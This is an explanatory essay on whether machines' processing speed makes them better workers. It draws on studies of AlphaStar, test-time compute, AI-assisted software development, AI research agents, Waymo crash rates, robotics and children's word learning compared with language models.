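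If computers passed the brain's level in 2008, they have had enough computing power to run a comparable mind since then, and the obstacle has been working out what software to run. This matters for the argument that machines will excel at every task because their computing power keeps doubling. Forecasters such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil also emphasised the date when hardware would match the brain, though both recognised that software was a separate problem and made further arguments about it. More doublings still help, because they make training cheaper and let researchers try more ideas.

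Computing power is also a poor guide to output. The clock-speed post estimates that a leading language model of its time needed $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ FLOP per token. At $10^{15}$ FLOP/s, a brain would have enough computing power to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, or 4,000 to 40,000 bits per second, but a person types at 10 bits per second. Some of the difference arises because the brain also uses computing power for seeing, balancing and other tasks during typing, and some may reflect how differently brains and chips work.

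### What bits per second can't measure

A hardware random-number generator can emit gigabits per second, a hundred million times the typist's rate, without accomplishing anything. Its output has the highest possible entropy, since nobody can guess the next bit. Zheng and Meister's measure correctly gives the generator a rate of zero because it subtracts noise. All of the output counts as noise, since knowing the task doesn't help anyone predict a random bit.

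The measure does not penalize systematic errors. If a typist shifts both hands one key to the right, every letter comes out wrong, but the manuscript determines each one just as reliably as before, so the typist still scores 10 bits per second. The subtraction removes only randomness, so throughput has to mean *correct* output if it is to measure performance.

Correct output can also be useless, as when a processor multiplies arbitrary pairs of numbers and produces gigabits per second without an error. A pathologist who decides whether a tumour is malignant produces at most one bit. If she takes ten minutes, her throughput is under 0.002 bits per second, and a program that answered the same question correctly in a millisecond would have 600,000 times her throughput. But patients would not choose the program for its speed if it was right less often than she was.

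## Whether faster processing yields better and more finished work

If a pathologist takes ten minutes to judge a tumour and a program takes a millisecond, the program could use the remaining time to check its answer. Its speed would then improve its quality if the checking made it right more often. The argument that speed will make machines outperform people across tasks holds only if something like this happens in every task. It is most likely to happen in computer work, because the machine rarely has to wait for anything physical.

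### Winning at StarCraft by speed

In the video game StarCraft II, each player runs an economy and commands an army in real time. In December 2018, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat the professionals TLO and MaNa by five games to nil each. DeepMind said that the program acted at about human speed, and the raw action counts seemed to support this. *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) reports that AlphaStar averaged 180 actions a minute in its second game against MaNa, while MaNa averaged 270. In their fastest five seconds, AlphaStar reached a rate of 495 actions a minute and MaNa reached 615.

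MaNa reached his highest action rate early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them orders, while AlphaStar reached its highest rate in battle, where every action mattered and none missed its target. Korzekwa found that professionals usually peak at 200 to 350 actions a minute in combat, with no clear case above 450. Every AlphaStar win against MaNa included a burst of nearly 500. Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, though he thinks this is harder to prove than DeepMind's critics assumed.

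DeepMind later tightened the limits. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues allowed AlphaStar at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, or 264 a minute, and it reacted with a delay of about 110 milliseconds. They capped its actions because the game was designed with human limits in mind, so a player without them is in effect playing a different game. Under the cap, AlphaStar still placed above 99.8% of ranked players on the European server, so it no longer needed superhuman speed to beat nearly everyone.

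Vinyals and his colleagues also trained smaller versions under different caps on actions. Much tighter caps made the program play worse, but so did looser ones. They suggest that a program allowed more actions focuses on fine control of units during training and learns fewer strategies. Older StarCraft programs had never beaten even a strong amateur, though some took tens of thousands of actions a minute. Speed can decide a battle between two competent players, but it didn't make up for poor strategy.

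### Buying accuracy with extra computation

Language models can use their speed to improve an answer by reasoning at greater length, or by attempting the task many times and keeping the best attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a $p = 5\%$ chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 64% after 20 attempts and over 99% after 100. The attempts can run in parallel, so the user waits no longer than for a single attempt.

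Picking out the right attempt is the difficult part. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) tested a small model on mathematics problems. Increasing the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct attempt from 82.9% to 98.44%. But when the system had to choose one answer, by majority vote or with a second model that scored the attempts, the largest improvement in the share answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

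*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) explains why voting stalls. A vote returns the model's most common answer, which needn't be the correct one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time. A vote among a thousand attempts will almost always return that wrong answer, so it does worse than a single attempt. In such cases, extra attempts help only if something can recognise a correct answer. Tests can do this for computer code, although wrong code can pass an incomplete set of tests. A proof assistant (a program that checks every step) does it for mathematical proofs, but most tasks have no such checker.

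Longer reasoning doesn't need a checker, but it also has diminishing returns. *GIM* (2026) tested models at four "thinking budgets", from low to extra high. Moving from low to medium raised scores on spatial and intuitive questions by 0.42 logits, roughly enough to turn an even chance of a correct answer into 60%. On questions about constraints, the gain was 0.17 logits, which would raise an even chance to about 54%. GPT 5.4 Pro gained only 0.012 logits from the last step, well within the measurement error. Extra reasoning can even do harm, since *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) associates it with models abandoning correct answers.

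On long tasks, results seem to keep improving with extra computation for longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had seven models attack two simulated computer networks. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. The Decoder reports a broader AISI study of seven benchmarks, in which larger budgets raised success rates by up to 25%. However, *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with AI risk, argues from other benchmark data that performance levels off.

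Task length may explain much of the disagreement. Across 289 software and cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that the minimum number of tokens any model needed to solve a task rose with the time the task takes a person. Extra tokens therefore soon stop helping on a short question, while a model attempting a long cyberattack may run out of tokens before it finishes. AISI reported "no plateau", but its results rose with the logarithm of the token budget, so returns still diminished. If raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens produces a certain gain, a second gain of the same size requires raising it to 1 billion. The extra computation also erodes the speed advantage. One copy of a model writing 100 tokens a second would take more than eleven days to write 100 million.

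People also get better results with more time, so the comparison depends on how much time people and agents get. METR's RE-Bench (2024) tested agents and human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems, with the same time limits and automatic scoring. The agents scored higher when both had two hours, but the people scored higher when both had longer, because they made better use of the extra time.

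Agents have since improved at this kind of work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists several tasks on which agents have beaten expert results, such as speeding up the training of a small language model and using weaker models to train stronger ones. So people no longer lead at longer budgets on at least some engineering tasks. A computer can score all of the listed tasks, so an agent can keep trying things and measuring the results until its budget runs out.

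### When only one step gets faster

Most jobs have several steps, and a machine may speed up only some of them. Suppose a team needs ten weeks to release a new version of its program and spends four of them writing code. If coding becomes 10 times faster, it takes 0.4 weeks, and the release takes 6.4 weeks instead of 10. The whole is then only $10/6.4 \approx 1.56$ times faster. The general rule is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a step takes a fraction $f$ of the total time and becomes $s$ times faster, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

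$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

| Share of the time spent on the faster step | Step 10 times faster | Step 100 times faster | Step takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.56 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 17 | 20 |

Making coding a hundred times faster instead of ten hardly matters in the first row, because the other six weeks remain, but it matters a lot in the last row. The benefit of a machine's speed therefore depends mainly on how much of the job the machine can do.

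Amdahl's law assumes that speeding up one step doesn't change how long the other steps take. In practice, they could take more time if faster coding gives reviewers more to read, or less if machines help with them too.

### What happened to software developers

In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them faster, and afterwards they still thought it had.

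METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

METR calls these data unreliable and thinks the true speedup is probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task took.

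People's own estimates are much higher. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but said the value of the work had increased only 1.4 to 2 times. METR is wary of the size of these numbers, partly because developers in the 2025 trial had misjudged their own speed. The gap between the two answers is still informative, because it shows that respondents themselves saw a smaller gain in value than in speed.

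Company records avoid the problem of self-reports. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of pull requests, or proposed changes to a program's code. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09.

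He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the output of coworkers over the same months. Their main estimate was that AI raised output by 46%. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, then kept growing with use. Developers chose when to start, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and other methods gave lower estimates. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so He and colleagues regard the result as closer to an upper bound than an average.

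The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Changes written by AI also took about 20% longer to go from first human review to acceptance, even after He and colleagues adjusted for the size of the changes.

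More code doesn't necessarily mean more finished software, either. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. Commits, which are saved changes to code, rose by 40% with tools that complete a line of code, by a cumulative 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with agents that work on their own. Releases rose by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

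Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another. It is zero for left and right shoes, where extra left shoes are useless, and high for two brands of petrol. In a textbook formula that gives AI work $A$ and human effort $H$ equal weight, an elasticity of 0.25 means that output is

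$$Y = \left(\tfrac12 A^{-3} + \tfrac12 H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}.$$

If AI work and human effort both start at 1, and AI work rises by 180%, to 2.8, while human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Output never rises by more than 26%, however much AI work increases. The equal weights are only illustrative, but the example shows how a large increase in coding could lead to a small increase in releases.

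Demirer and colleagues also checked four app marketplaces and found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use. Users have limited time to try apps, and faster programming doesn't change that. In the earlier paper *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) similarly estimate that AI was writing 29% of Python functions in the United States but that output increased by only 3.6%.

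### A fast rewrite and two rejected papers

Individual projects can gain far more from speed than the average over thousands of projects. Bun is a widely used program for running and packaging JavaScript, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in a language called Zig. In 2026 he used an unreleased Claude model to translate it into Rust, which took 11 days. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how he ran 64 copies of the model at once. They translated 535,496 lines in about two days, or roughly three lines a second. Two further AI reviews checked each change for faults. The result didn't compile at first, and fixing about 1,600 errors took another 12 hours.

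Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He says Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, has run on the new version since June, and that "barely anyone noticed". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) checked part of this on his own computer. He found a version of Bun inside Claude Code that was newer than any public release, which he considered convincing evidence for Sumner's claim.

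The task suited machines unusually well because the old program showed what the new one had to do, many copies of the model could work on separate pieces in parallel, and the Rust compiler immediately rejected many mistakes. Even so, translation took only two of the eleven days. If the model had translated the program instantly and the rest had taken as long, the port would still have taken nine days.

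Kirgis and colleagues gave the central questions of two unpublished AI research papers to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and graphics processors for experiments. Its goal was to produce a paper worthy of a leading conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' work on a scale from 1 to 6.

The agents did all the engineering themselves, including hundreds of experiments, although most of the researchers whom Kirgis and colleagues had surveyed beforehand expected them to run into errors they couldn't fix. But the graders gave the papers a 2 and a 1, both clear rejections. One agent had tried a few methods that failed and concluded that no method of that kind could work, which its grader called "a huge leap".

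Lack of time doesn't explain the failures, and a faster model that made the same choices would have produced the same weak papers sooner. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. One had planned 42 hours of open exploration but settled on an approach after 5. The agents repeatedly consulted AI reviewers, which pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. They mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to start again with a better design.

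Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-wrote the study, expect AI to change the economy slowly. Repeating one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model, produced a similar result, and Kirgis and colleagues plan more tests with newer models.

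### Letting machines do the checking

Speed is the main limit when a task has a clear definition of success, a computer can check the result, and the work splits into parts. Examples include translating a program, searching for a formal proof and tuning a training script. Speed also matters in real-time contests, such as a StarCraft battle or a live text debate. But a company's new code often has to wait for someone to review it, a new app for people to try it, and research for experiments. The quality of research also depends on choosing which experiments to run.

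Someone who holds the speed view can reply that people do the reviewing now only because machines have not taken it over yet. Amdahl's law supports this reply. If coding takes 40% of the time and reviewing another 40%, speeding up both by a factor of 100 makes the whole process 4.8 times faster, compared with 1.66 times for coding alone. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before. Undone changes are a crude measure, though, because they miss unnoticed defects and code that will be hard to maintain.

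Human review is declining elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI, and the rate for changes with such traces was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, so a few very active contributors may account for it. Among the most automated contributors, termed "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%. These figures show that people are checking less, but they do not establish that machines check well enough to replace them.

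An AI reviewer is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the AI that wrote the code. Suppose 10% of changes contain a serious mistake and the reviewer misses one mistake in ten. Then 1% of changes go through with a serious mistake. But if half of the mistakes come from a blind spot that the writer and reviewer share, the reviewer misses all of those, and the figure rises to 5.5%. Faster processing doesn't fix this, because running the same reviewer again will miss the same mistakes.

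The evidence on AI reviewers of research is inconclusive. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, and the human graders agreed with it. But both papers were bad, so we can't tell whether the reviewer recognises good work or rejects everything. If it can tell good work from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train better AI researchers, which Kirgis and colleagues think could bring quick progress.

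Experiments would still take time even with a perfect reviewer. One of the two agents ended by running a nine-hour test on three graphics processors, which showed that its last idea didn't work. A faster model would not have shortened the test.

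## Driving and manual work, where machines react faster

Physical tasks are a good test of the argument from speed, because machines have reacted faster than people for decades. Anti-lock brakes, which carmakers began fitting in the 1970s, release and reapply the brakes several times a second, faster than any driver could. Driverless cars did not follow soon afterwards, which suggests that good driving takes more than quick reactions. Yet Zheng and Meister already find it quaint to ask whether such cars will match people.

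Quick reactions certainly help. A car travelling at speed $v$ stops after a distance

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $t$ is the delay before it starts to brake and $a$ is the deceleration. Suppose a child runs into the road 25 metres ahead of a car doing 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres a second. A surprised driver typically takes about 1.5 seconds to brake, and the car covers 20 metres in that time. If it then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it hits the child at about 24 miles an hour. If a driverless car's sensors, computer and brakes together take 0.3 seconds (an assumed figure, since the delay varies between systems), it stops after 17 metres, with 8 to spare.

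A person who had noticed children on the pavement and slowed to 20 miles an hour would also stop in time, because the car would need only 19 metres even with the full 1.5-second delay. Anticipation can therefore make up for slow reactions, and it proved much harder to build into a machine than quick reactions did.

### Why quick reactions weren't enough

Google started its self-driving project in 2009. The project became the company Waymo, which opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded American research body. The service opened over forty years after the first anti-lock brakes.

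The delay arises partly because a car's software has to identify what to react to. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian. Federal investigators found that its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. A surprised driver needs less than a third of that time to start braking.

A machine can drive badly despite a computer's fast reactions. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a University of Michigan test of Autoware, open-source driving software that many researchers use. Autoware first took something like a driving test in simulation, covering 14 skills. It failed a skill if it had a collision in any of the cases, and it passed only 6. It had a collision in 79% of cases where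 someone crossed the road away from a crosswalk, and in 71% where an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. It was also often too timid, overreacting in 81% of cases where another vehicle cut in ahead of it.

Liu and colleagues then tested Autoware in simulated city traffic modelled on real drivers. Despite its faster reactions, it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver in Michigan, who crashes about once every 330,000 miles. Autoware is probably well behind commercial systems, so we can't infer much about Waymo from this result.

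People crash so rarely that ordinary test drives can miss most of the causes. To find dangerous situations sooner, Liu and colleagues made the simulated drivers around Autoware behave dangerously more often than real drivers do, then corrected for the difference. If a manoeuvre happens 1,000 times as often in the simulation as on the road, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. The test exposed previously unknown faults, such as stopping unexpectedly at certain roundabouts, and Autoware's developers then fixed them.

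Developers also have to show that the car they have built is safe. Liu and colleagues cite studies suggesting this could take hundreds of millions of miles of driving. More computing power shortens simulations but not road tests.

### How often Waymo's cars crash

The best independent comparison is *Rise of the machines*, a preprint submitted to a journal by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), who all worked on the IIHS study. They could calculate crash rates only for Waymo, because other companies don't publish enough mileage data.

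Their main difficulty was that, until 2025, American regulators required companies to report even trivial contact, while people fail to report about half of their crashes to the police. Teoh and colleagues read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22%. Of these, 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver, which had covered about 50 million miles. For the human baseline, the researchers used police-reported crashes in the same urban areas and years, over about 222 billion miles. They excluded motorways because driverless Waymos didn't use them.

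Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers. The table gives Waymo's rate as a percentage of the human rate.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate, human rate = 100% | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 32% | 25–40% |
| Someone injured | 14 | 19% | 11–32% |
| Only one vehicle involved | 4 | 15% | 6–40% |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 39% | 26–59% |
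| Hit the vehicle in front | 2 | 9% | 2–37% |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 60% | 35–103% |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 119% | 38–369% |

For being hit from behind and for crashes with cyclists, the interval includes 100%, so the data can't rule out that Waymo does no better than people. There were only three cyclist crashes, which is too few to tell us much. In Phoenix, Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than people's, and in San Francisco it was 35% lower. In Austin it was about the same, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

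Waymo's newer figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of 58). The cyclist result looks much better with more miles, with 9 injury crashes where people would have had 65. Waymo's methods have passed peer review, most recently in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), which covered 56.7 million miles.

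Waymo and the IIHS researchers calculate the human baseline differently. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the human injury-crash rate because an estimated 32% of these crashes are never reported to police. The IIHS researchers, Teoh and colleagues, make neither adjustment. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and theirs is 1.27.

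The choice of baseline makes a large difference in San Francisco. Waymo's own rate there is 0.67, which is 90% below Waymo's baseline but only 47% below the baseline from Teoh and colleagues. The second comparison is unfair to Waymo because Waymo's count includes minor injuries that Teoh and colleagues would leave out. Waymo still has the lower rate in both comparisons, so the direction of the result looks solid, though its size is less certain.

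Deaths are a different matter. Over the period that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, and Waymo had none in 50 million. A fleet exactly as dangerous as people would expect 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance, so its chance of having none would be

$$e^{-1.1} \approx 33\%.$$

At the same human rate, drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo's record would differ clearly from people's only if it had at most one. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare deaths.

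Its results also come from five metropolitan areas with little snow, and the published comparison covers only surface streets. When a car meets something unusual, it can ask a person at a remote centre to help interpret the scene, so the record is for cars that could get human help in some of the rare situations that make driving hard. The National Transportation Safety Board has opened an investigation into a crash in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old in a school zone and caused minor injuries.

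Many of the cars also have nobody inside to be hurt, including 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed in the IIHS data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint comparing driverless cars from all American operators with human drivers, found that 28% of the driverless cars' more serious crashes injured someone, compared with 66% of the human drivers'. Leaving out the empty cars raised the driverless figure to 44%, which closed about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard. Empty cars therefore can't explain why crashes in which any vehicle's airbag went off fell by 82%, as much as injury crashes did.

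### How much of the lead comes from speed

If Waymo's cars are safer because they react faster, the effect should be clearest when the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. Waymo's rate of hitting the vehicle in front was 91% lower than that of human drivers, although this figure is based on only two crashes. Jang found the same pattern across operators. In rear-end crashes above a certain severity, driverless cars were the rear vehicle about an eighth as often as they were the front vehicle. Human drivers were in each position equally often.

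But people often hit the car ahead because they are looking at a phone or following too closely. A machine that reacted no faster than an attentive person would avoid many of these crashes by never looking away. Waymo's 85% lower rate of single-vehicle crashes also suggests that machines can avoid crashes without reacting faster, because drink, tiredness and speeding cause many of them. Teoh and colleagues note that their human baseline includes impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo designs its cars to keep to the speed limit, which reduces the need for quick reactions.

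To separate speed from steady attention, researchers would need the crash rate of people who are sober and watching the road, but nobody records how many miles people drive in that state. Waymo uses a model of such a driver in its safety tests, but says the missing mileage makes a comparable crash rate hard to produce. Having newer cars explains little of Waymo's lead over human drivers. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which Waymo describes as still under peer review, found 88% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers as a whole, and 86% fewer than for people driving recent models.

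Quick reactions give a car little protection from the driver behind, and could do harm if the car brakes sooner than that driver expects. Jang looked for signs of this and found that driverless cars were stationary in 52% of their rear-end crashes, compared with 65% for human-driven cars. Driverless cars therefore don't seem to stop unusually often before they are hit, but sudden braking could still do harm, since a car can be braking hard and still be moving when it is hit.

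In Waymo's newer figures, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, while front-to-rear injury crashes fell by only 48% and now make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. If most of these still involve someone running into a Waymo, as in the IIHS data, the slow reactions of human drivers limit how safe a fast machine can be. Zheng and Meister predict roads without human drivers, where that limit would disappear.

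### Moravec's paradox

Drivers mostly have to avoid hitting objects, while cooks and plumbers have to grip, push and twist them. Machines can also handle objects extremely fast. In 2025 a machine built by Purdue University students solved a Rubik's Cube in 0.103 seconds, using motors attached directly to the cube. Tommy Cherry spent about 7 seconds turning the cube in his blindfolded record. But when OpenAI had a five-fingered robot hand solve the cube in 2019, it succeeded on the hardest scrambles only 20% of the time. The computer chose the moves easily, and the hard part was making them without dropping the cube.

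The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox, in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it was comparatively easy to get computers to play draughts or do intelligence tests as well as an adult, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. His explanation was that animals have been evolving to sense and move well for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent, so people find walking easy and algebra hard.

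This fits well with Zheng and Meister's account of how the brain evolved. They point out that only organisms that move around have nervous systems, and that the earliest ones probably guided animals towards food and away from predators. They think human thought reuses the same machinery to navigate among ideas. If Sauerbrei is right that the unconscious control of movement accounts for most of a person's information throughput, manual work would also demand more processing than it seems to.

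The evolutionary account explains why people misjudge which tasks are hard better than it predicts what machines will learn next. Vision also evolved long ago, yet neural networks could recognise objects in photographs years before they could write a decent essay. A more practical explanation is that the internet has plenty of pictures and text but no comparable record of what fingers feel when they tighten a nut.

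Robots have since taken on tasks beyond the cube, but they still struggle with household work. In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, an academic contest held in late 2025, programs controlled a simulated robot as it attempted 50 household jobs. The winner scored 26%, with partial credit for unfinished jobs. Simulation results are only a rough guide to how a robot would perform in a real kitchen, and newer systems may do considerably better.

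Physics also limits how much speed can help. A robot carrying a bowl of soup can't go much faster than a waiter without spilling it. Factories get around such limits by arranging the work to suit the machine, as the Purdue students did when they fixed motors to the cube, but a plumber has to work with whatever pipes are behind the wall. Judging a robot plumber would also require a human baseline. Police crash records provide one for driving, but nobody keeps a similar record of leaking pipes.

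## How much data and time people and machines need to learn

The lack of recorded touch data would matter much less if a robot could learn from as few examples as an apprentice plumber does. But whether people or machines learn more efficiently depends on whether one measures the examples, time or energy they use.

### Words, years and kilowatt-hours

By the age of 13, a child has heard or read about 100 million words, according to Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*. That is some 21,000 words a day. Developers train the largest language models on about $10^{13}$ tokens. At 1.3 tokens a word, this comes to $7.7 \times 10^{12}$ words, so the model gets

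$$\frac{7.7 \times 10^{12}}{10^8} \approx 77{,}000$$

times as many words as the child. Someone who read 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 58,500 years to get through the model's text, roughly eleven times as long as writing has existed. Training takes only months because thousands of chips work at once.

The figure for the child is the less certain of the two. Saldaña Ulloa gives a range of 50 to 200 million words, while *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) estimates between 100 million and a billion. At a billion words, the ratio falls to 7,700.

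Mordecki roughly compares the energy use of the brain, which runs on 20 watts, with that of training a model, which takes megawatts for months. A brain uses about 2,300 kilowatt-hours in 13 years. If a training run draws 10 megawatts for 100 days (an assumed figure), it uses 24 million kilowatt-hours.

| Measure | Person to age 13 | Large model | Which needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 100 million | 7.7 trillion | person, by a factor of 77,000 |
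| Time | 13 years | 100 days | model, by a factor of 47 |
| Total energy | 2,300 kWh | 24 million kWh | person, by a factor of about 10,000 |
| Energy per word | 82 joules | 11 joules | model, by a factor of 7 |

The last row depends heavily on the assumed power. A run that drew more than about 73 megawatts for the same time and text would use more energy per word than the brain. The brain's energy also pays for seeing, walking and everything else a child does. On the other side, a developer can copy a trained model as often as needed, whereas every child has to start from the beginning. The training run in the table uses as much energy as the brains of about 10,000 children, so its energy cost looks much better if its copies end up doing the work of a million people. (Running the copies takes energy too.)

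A 13-year-old and a large model have learned very different things, so none of these ratios compares the data needed to reach the same result. To compare sample efficiency, researchers have to give both learners similar input and test them on the same skill. They have done this mostly with the language of young children.

### Children speed up and models don't

Young children get better at learning words as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used checklists on which parents had marked the words their children could say. They covered 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning American English, Norwegian or Japanese. Frank pictures each word as a bucket and each time a child hears it as a drop, and the child knows the word once its bucket is full. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow with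 age $t$ in proportion to

$$t^{\kappa}.$$

If $\kappa = 1$, all drops are the same size, and the odds of saying a word double when the child's age doubles. Frank's estimates of $\kappa$ for his five datasets range from 10.6 to 13.3, so later drops are much bigger. Suppose a typical child has a 1% chance of saying a certain word at 12 months. With $\kappa = 1$, the chance at 24 months would be 2%. With $\kappa = 10.6$, the odds would rise by a factor of $2^{10.6} \approx 1{,}550$, and the chance would be 94%. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, but a preschooler who hears "ibex" a few times at the zoo may repeat it the next day.

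Frank then trained GPT-2 models, an early design, on 24 million words of speech to children, about as much as a three-year-old has heard. Their values of $\kappa$ clustered around 1. He also trained a series of models on growing amounts of speech, starting from half a million words, and again found no acceleration. Applying the same word-by-word method to the children's data still gave high values, so the method doesn't explain the difference between children and models.

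The result fits a known pattern in how language models improve:

$$L = E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the model's prediction error, $D$ is the amount of training data, $E$ is the error that no amount of data can remove, and $B$ and $\beta$ are constants. Every doubling of $D$ removes the same fraction of the avoidable error. If $\beta$ is 0.3, for example, halving the avoidable error takes ten times as much data, and halving it again takes another tenfold increase.

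Some of the children's acceleration may have little to do with how they learn from experience. Frank's $\kappa$ tracks age, and a two-year-old has a more mature brain and better control of the mouth than a one-year-old. A child who understood a word but couldn't yet say it counted as not knowing it. Frank also suggests that children use the words and grammar they already know to work out new words, but his data can't separate this from maturation.

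Large models also learn to learn, and can pick up a new word from a single explanation in a conversation. But they acquire this ability late. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the circuits needed for this develop only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times as many words as a 13-year-old has heard or read.

### Models that get a child's share of language

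In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) trained models on speech that particular children had heard at home. They used transcripts of videos of daily life in 20 English-speaking families, filmed from the child's point of view. They trained a separate model on each family's transcripts and further models on mixtures. The largest family dataset had about 725,000 tokens, and all 20 together had 2.8 million.

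One test checked whether the model gave the grammatical sentence in each pair a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. One of the model types averaged 55% when trained on a single family's speech and reached 67% when trained on every family's. It scored 50% on a test of everyday knowledge both times. Mixing speech from 20 families, with the total kept equal to the largest family's, made little difference.

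The experiment used little language even compared with what a child hears. Frank estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month, so 2.8 million tokens is about three months to just over two years of input. The transcripts also leave out most of what the children saw. A toddler who has watched cups fall off tables doesn't need anyone to say that they fall, so the fact may never appear in the transcripts.

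Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, used up to 100 million words of training text. The poverty of the stimulus argument comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who held that children hear too little relevant evidence to work out some rules of grammar, so they must have some knowledge of grammar from birth. For example, English speakers turn "The man who is tall can swim" into "Can the man who is tall swim?" and not "Is the man who tall can swim?" In the training text collected for the study, only about one sentence in 450 showed directly which rule for forming such questions is right.

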